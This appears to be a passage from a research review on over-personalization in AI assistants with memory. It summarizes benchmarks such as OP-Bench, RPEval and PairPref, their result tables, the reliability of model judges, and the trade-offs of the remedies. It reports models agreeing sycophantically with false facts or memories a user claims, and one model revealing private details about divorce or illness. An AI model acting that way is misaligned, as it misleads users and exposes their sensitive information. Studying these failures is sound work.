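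Models were least likely to act on preferences related to health and therapy, where a failure can do the most harm. However, every scenario in this study called for using the preference, so an assistant that brought up a user's allergy in every answer would have done well.

### Using a memory where it does not belong

Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, tested the opposite failure. They built 1,700 questions from long conversations by 20 speakers and looked for three faults:

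- **Irrelevance.** A user who works as an algorithm engineer asks for fun things to do with a visiting six-year-old nephew. The user's job has no place in the answer.
- **Repetition.** The assistant brings up the same memories in answer after answer. The researchers measured this by how similar its answers to related questions were.
- **Sycophancy.** The assistant agrees with the user when it shouldn't. For example, a user asks whether it remembers that they studied in Germany, which they never told it.

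The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26 to 61%. The table gives some of GPT-4o-mini's scores, where 100 is best. MemU is one of the more elaborate memory systems.

| Type of question | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the user's interests | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
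| Seemingly related, like the one about the nephew | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| Agreement with a false fact | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Agreement with a false memory | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |

The memory systems retrieved memories even when none were relevant to the question. The models then gave more than twice as much attention to each token of memory as to each token of the question.

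These figures do not show how often over-personalization happens in ordinary use, because reviewers kept a question only if the answer written with memory seemed less appropriate than the one written without it. They discarded 60% of the candidates. A model without memory also has an unfair advantage, since it has no memories to misuse. The repetition score is particularly hard to interpret, because a user with strong tastes may want similar answers to related questions.

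### Inferring what a request calls for

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, treat the decision to use a memory as an inference about what the user wants:

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m)

Here i is a possible intent, q is the request, and m is what the assistant remembers. The last term is how plausible the intent was before the request. The term before it is how likely a user with that intent is to phrase the request this way.

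In their example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help them sleep. Suppose that before the request, the assistant's memory makes it 70% likely that the user wants something rhythmic and 30% likely that they want something calm. Suppose also that a user who wanted rhythmic music would make this request 2% of the time, and one who wanted calm audio would make it 40% of the time. Multiplying each initial probability by the matching request rate gives 0.014 and 0.12, so the probability that the user wants something calm rises to about 90%. The assistant should ignore the remembered preference for this request, although the user still likes rhythmic music. The reward-rational choice model applies the same reasoning to instructions.

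The researchers turned this idea into a benchmark, RPEval. They had a language model write everyday requests, then preferences that an answer to each request should ignore, mix with general suggestions, or follow closely. People checked the final test set of 953 items. The table shows how often models and people chose the right treatment for a single preference.

| | Ignore | Mix | Follow | All |
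|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 51% |

The models were far worse than people at recognizing when to ignore a preference, even though they were prompted to judge whether it applied. With several preferences at once, people got every one right 73% of the time, compared with 2 to 6% for the models.

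The table gives only mixed support for the researchers' conclusion that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen 2.5-7B, did worst.

### The same request in two situations

A model can do well on separate tests of using and ignoring preferences by learning which topics go with which preferences. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) makes this harder by keeping the preference and the request the same and changing only the situation. In one example, a user who wants food so hot that it numbs the mouth asks what to order at a noodle place. The user is eating alone in one version, and in the other is sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

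GPT-5.5 wrote the benchmark's 1,227 such pairs, and other models checked them. The assistant always sees the relevant preference among 15 other memories. In one test, it chooses among four replies, of which one follows the preference, two ignore it, and one is off topic. In the other, it writes its own answer. The table shows the results for eight models from 2026.

| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Wrote suitable answers in both | Used the preference in both written answers |
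|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66% | 9% | 89% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 11% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58% | 18% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58% | 18% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55% | 14% | 81% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54% | 13% | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 24% | 4% | 92% |

In another pair, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee but has just enough credit on a wristband for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 correctly chose the reply that recommended ordinary drip coffee. But when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and walk to another café. Lu and colleagues suggest that models may treat a preference as a requirement and look for ways to satisfy it before checking whether it applies.

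The two percentages are not directly comparable. Choosing a reply is easier than writing an answer, partly because the replies and the situation give clues. Even without the stored preference, GPT-6 Astra chose the reply that followed it in 33% of the situations where it fit and 2% of those where it didn't. The standard for written answers is strict, because even implicit reliance on the preference counts as using it. The researchers also excluded pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities, such as by suggesting one dish if the user is alone and another if they have company.

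The intended answers are debatable. The researchers revised the situations in just over half of 200 pairs, and two people then reviewed all 200. Both reviewers accepted the reply that followed the preference in only 79% of the situations where it was supposed to be right. A perfect score may therefore be impossible, and Claude Opus 5's 66% is probably a better result than it appears.

### Histories based on real activity

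*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) started from more than a million records of what people liked, watched and skipped on social media. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools groups of about ten people with similar interests and draws new histories from each pool. GPT-5.5 then invented a name, a career, messages and chatbot conversations for each of 200 simulated users.

The records are therefore more realistic than invented ones, but each history mixes records from different people. Some apparent changes in a user's taste may come from this mixing. Nearly 64% of the records are skips, and the researchers never infer a preference from a single skip, because the person may have been in a hurry.

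The benchmark tests all three abilities, along with feed ranking and tasks such as replying to messages. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best overall score, 53.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 53.4%. The systems scored 75 to 87% on questions that needed no personalization, so they seem fairly good at ignoring the user's tastes when a question has nothing to do with them. PairPref is harder because the preference is always on topic, and only the situation makes it unsuitable.

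Condensing a user's history into a short written memory had opposite effects on two models. GPT-5.5's score for avoiding over-personalization fell from 75% to 71%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's rose from 57% to 70%. On a test involving sensitive events, such as a divorce or an illness, Gemini revealed private information in 37% of its answers with the full history and in 6.5% with a memory it had written itself. Gemini held back even better with a memory that GPT-5.5 had written, so its improvement did not depend on its own choice of what to leave out.

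Memory systems also differ in how well they handle outdated preferences. GPT-5.5 relied on an outdated preference in 26% of cases with a written memory and 51% with Mem0. A fact that matches a question's topic can be easy to retrieve even when it is no longer true.

### How far to trust simulated users and model judges

Language models wrote most of the users, requests and preferences in these tests, and often judged the answers too. For PersonaMem-v2, GPT-5 generated the data and three copies of GPT-5-Chat graded the written answers. A judge from the same family as the model that generated the data may miss that model's errors.

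RPEval's judge agreed closely with two human annotators, scoring 0.87 where 1 is perfect agreement. OP-Bench's judge correlated with human ratings at just under 0.7. Nobody compared PairPref's judge of written answers with people, so its figures of 4 to 18% are less certain than those for choosing a reply.

Comparisons of the same model with and without memory are more reliable than absolute scores, because a strict or lenient judge affects both scores. But a judge that rewards the appearance of personalization can still distort these comparisons, as the APM experiment shows. In the MyScholarQA study, model judges also favored personalized suggestions far more than people did.

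Simulated users also tend to have clearer and more consistent preferences than people, as the comparison of human and simulated editors showed, so scores for inferring preferences are probably too high. It is harder to predict the effect on tests of whether an assistant ignores a preference when it should. A real coffee lover with a free afternoon might be glad to walk to another café, and none of these benchmarks includes the judgment of the person whose preference it is.

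### What the remedies cost

Most remedies for over-personalization also make an assistant miss preferences it should use. The table compares four of these remedies. The results come from different tests, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable.

| Remedy | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only memories that bear on the question | Up to 20% better on OP-Bench | Up to 8.5% worse on a test of remembering the user |
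| Criticize and revise the draft, or reduce memories to a few findings | Up to 6.7% better on OP-Bench | Little or none |
| Tell the model that a true preference may not apply | Claude Opus 5 chose the preference wrongly in 3.6% of situations instead of 11.5% | It chose the preference rightly in 67.6% instead of 76.4% |
| Infer the user's intent before answering | Errors 26% less severe on RPEval | A small increase in ignored preferences |

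The last of these, RP-Reasoner, approximates the formula for inferring intent. For each possible intent, a model predicts how the user would have phrased the request and compares that with the actual wording. It also ranks the intents by their plausibility given the user's preferences, then picks the one with the best combined rank. Comparing the wording alone ignores too many preferences, while ranking by plausibility alone uses too many.

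RPEval reports that this method fixed about 80% of failures collected from a commercial assistant. Simply reminding the model to check whether preferences applied raised the average severity of errors in those answers from 1.9 to 3.3 out of 5. In PairPref, the stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing both answers from 18% to 27%, but Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse with it.

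A separate step that decides only whether a preference applies looks promising. One such classifier approved the preference in 88% of the situations where it fit and 25% of those where it didn't. Lu and colleagues did not test whether a model would follow that decision when writing an answer.

Training can help a model infer preferences, but its effect on whether the model leaves out preferences that don't apply is mostly unknown. PersonaMem-v2 used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, which then scored 54% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 46% for GPT-5-Chat. A version that learned to keep a short written memory scored 55%. The training and test questions came from the same process and mainly reward using a preference, so the training could make over-personalization worse. Training on pairs of situations like those in PairPref would reward both using a preference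 and leaving it out.

Personalization can also affect the rest of an answer. In the APM experiments, routing lowered Qwen 3.5-27B's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on a test of truthfulness and by 14 on a test of age bias.

Whether a remedy does more good than harm depends on how often remembered preferences apply. For Claude Opus 5, the stricter prompt lowered wrong uses by 7.9 percentage points and right uses by 8.8. If a preference applied to 100 of 1,000 requests on its topic, the prompt would prevent about 71 wrong uses and lose about nine right ones. If it applied to 900 of them, the prompt would prevent about eight wrong uses and lose about 79 right ones.

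The stakes matter as well. If p is the probability that a preference applies, an assistant should use it when

p × (cost of wrongly leaving it out) > (1 − p) × (cost of wrongly using it)

Wrongly applying a taste in coffee may be about as bad as wrongly ignoring it, so the assistant should use the preference if it is more likely than not to apply. If serving peanuts to someone with an allergy is 100 times as bad as avoiding them needlessly, the assistant should avoid them whenever the probability of an allergy is above about 1%. If mentioning a user's divorce at the wrong moment is ten times as bad as failing to mention it at the right one, the assistant should be at least 91% sure the moment is right before mentioning it. The assistant can often use a memory without mentioning it, for example by suggesting recipes without peanuts.
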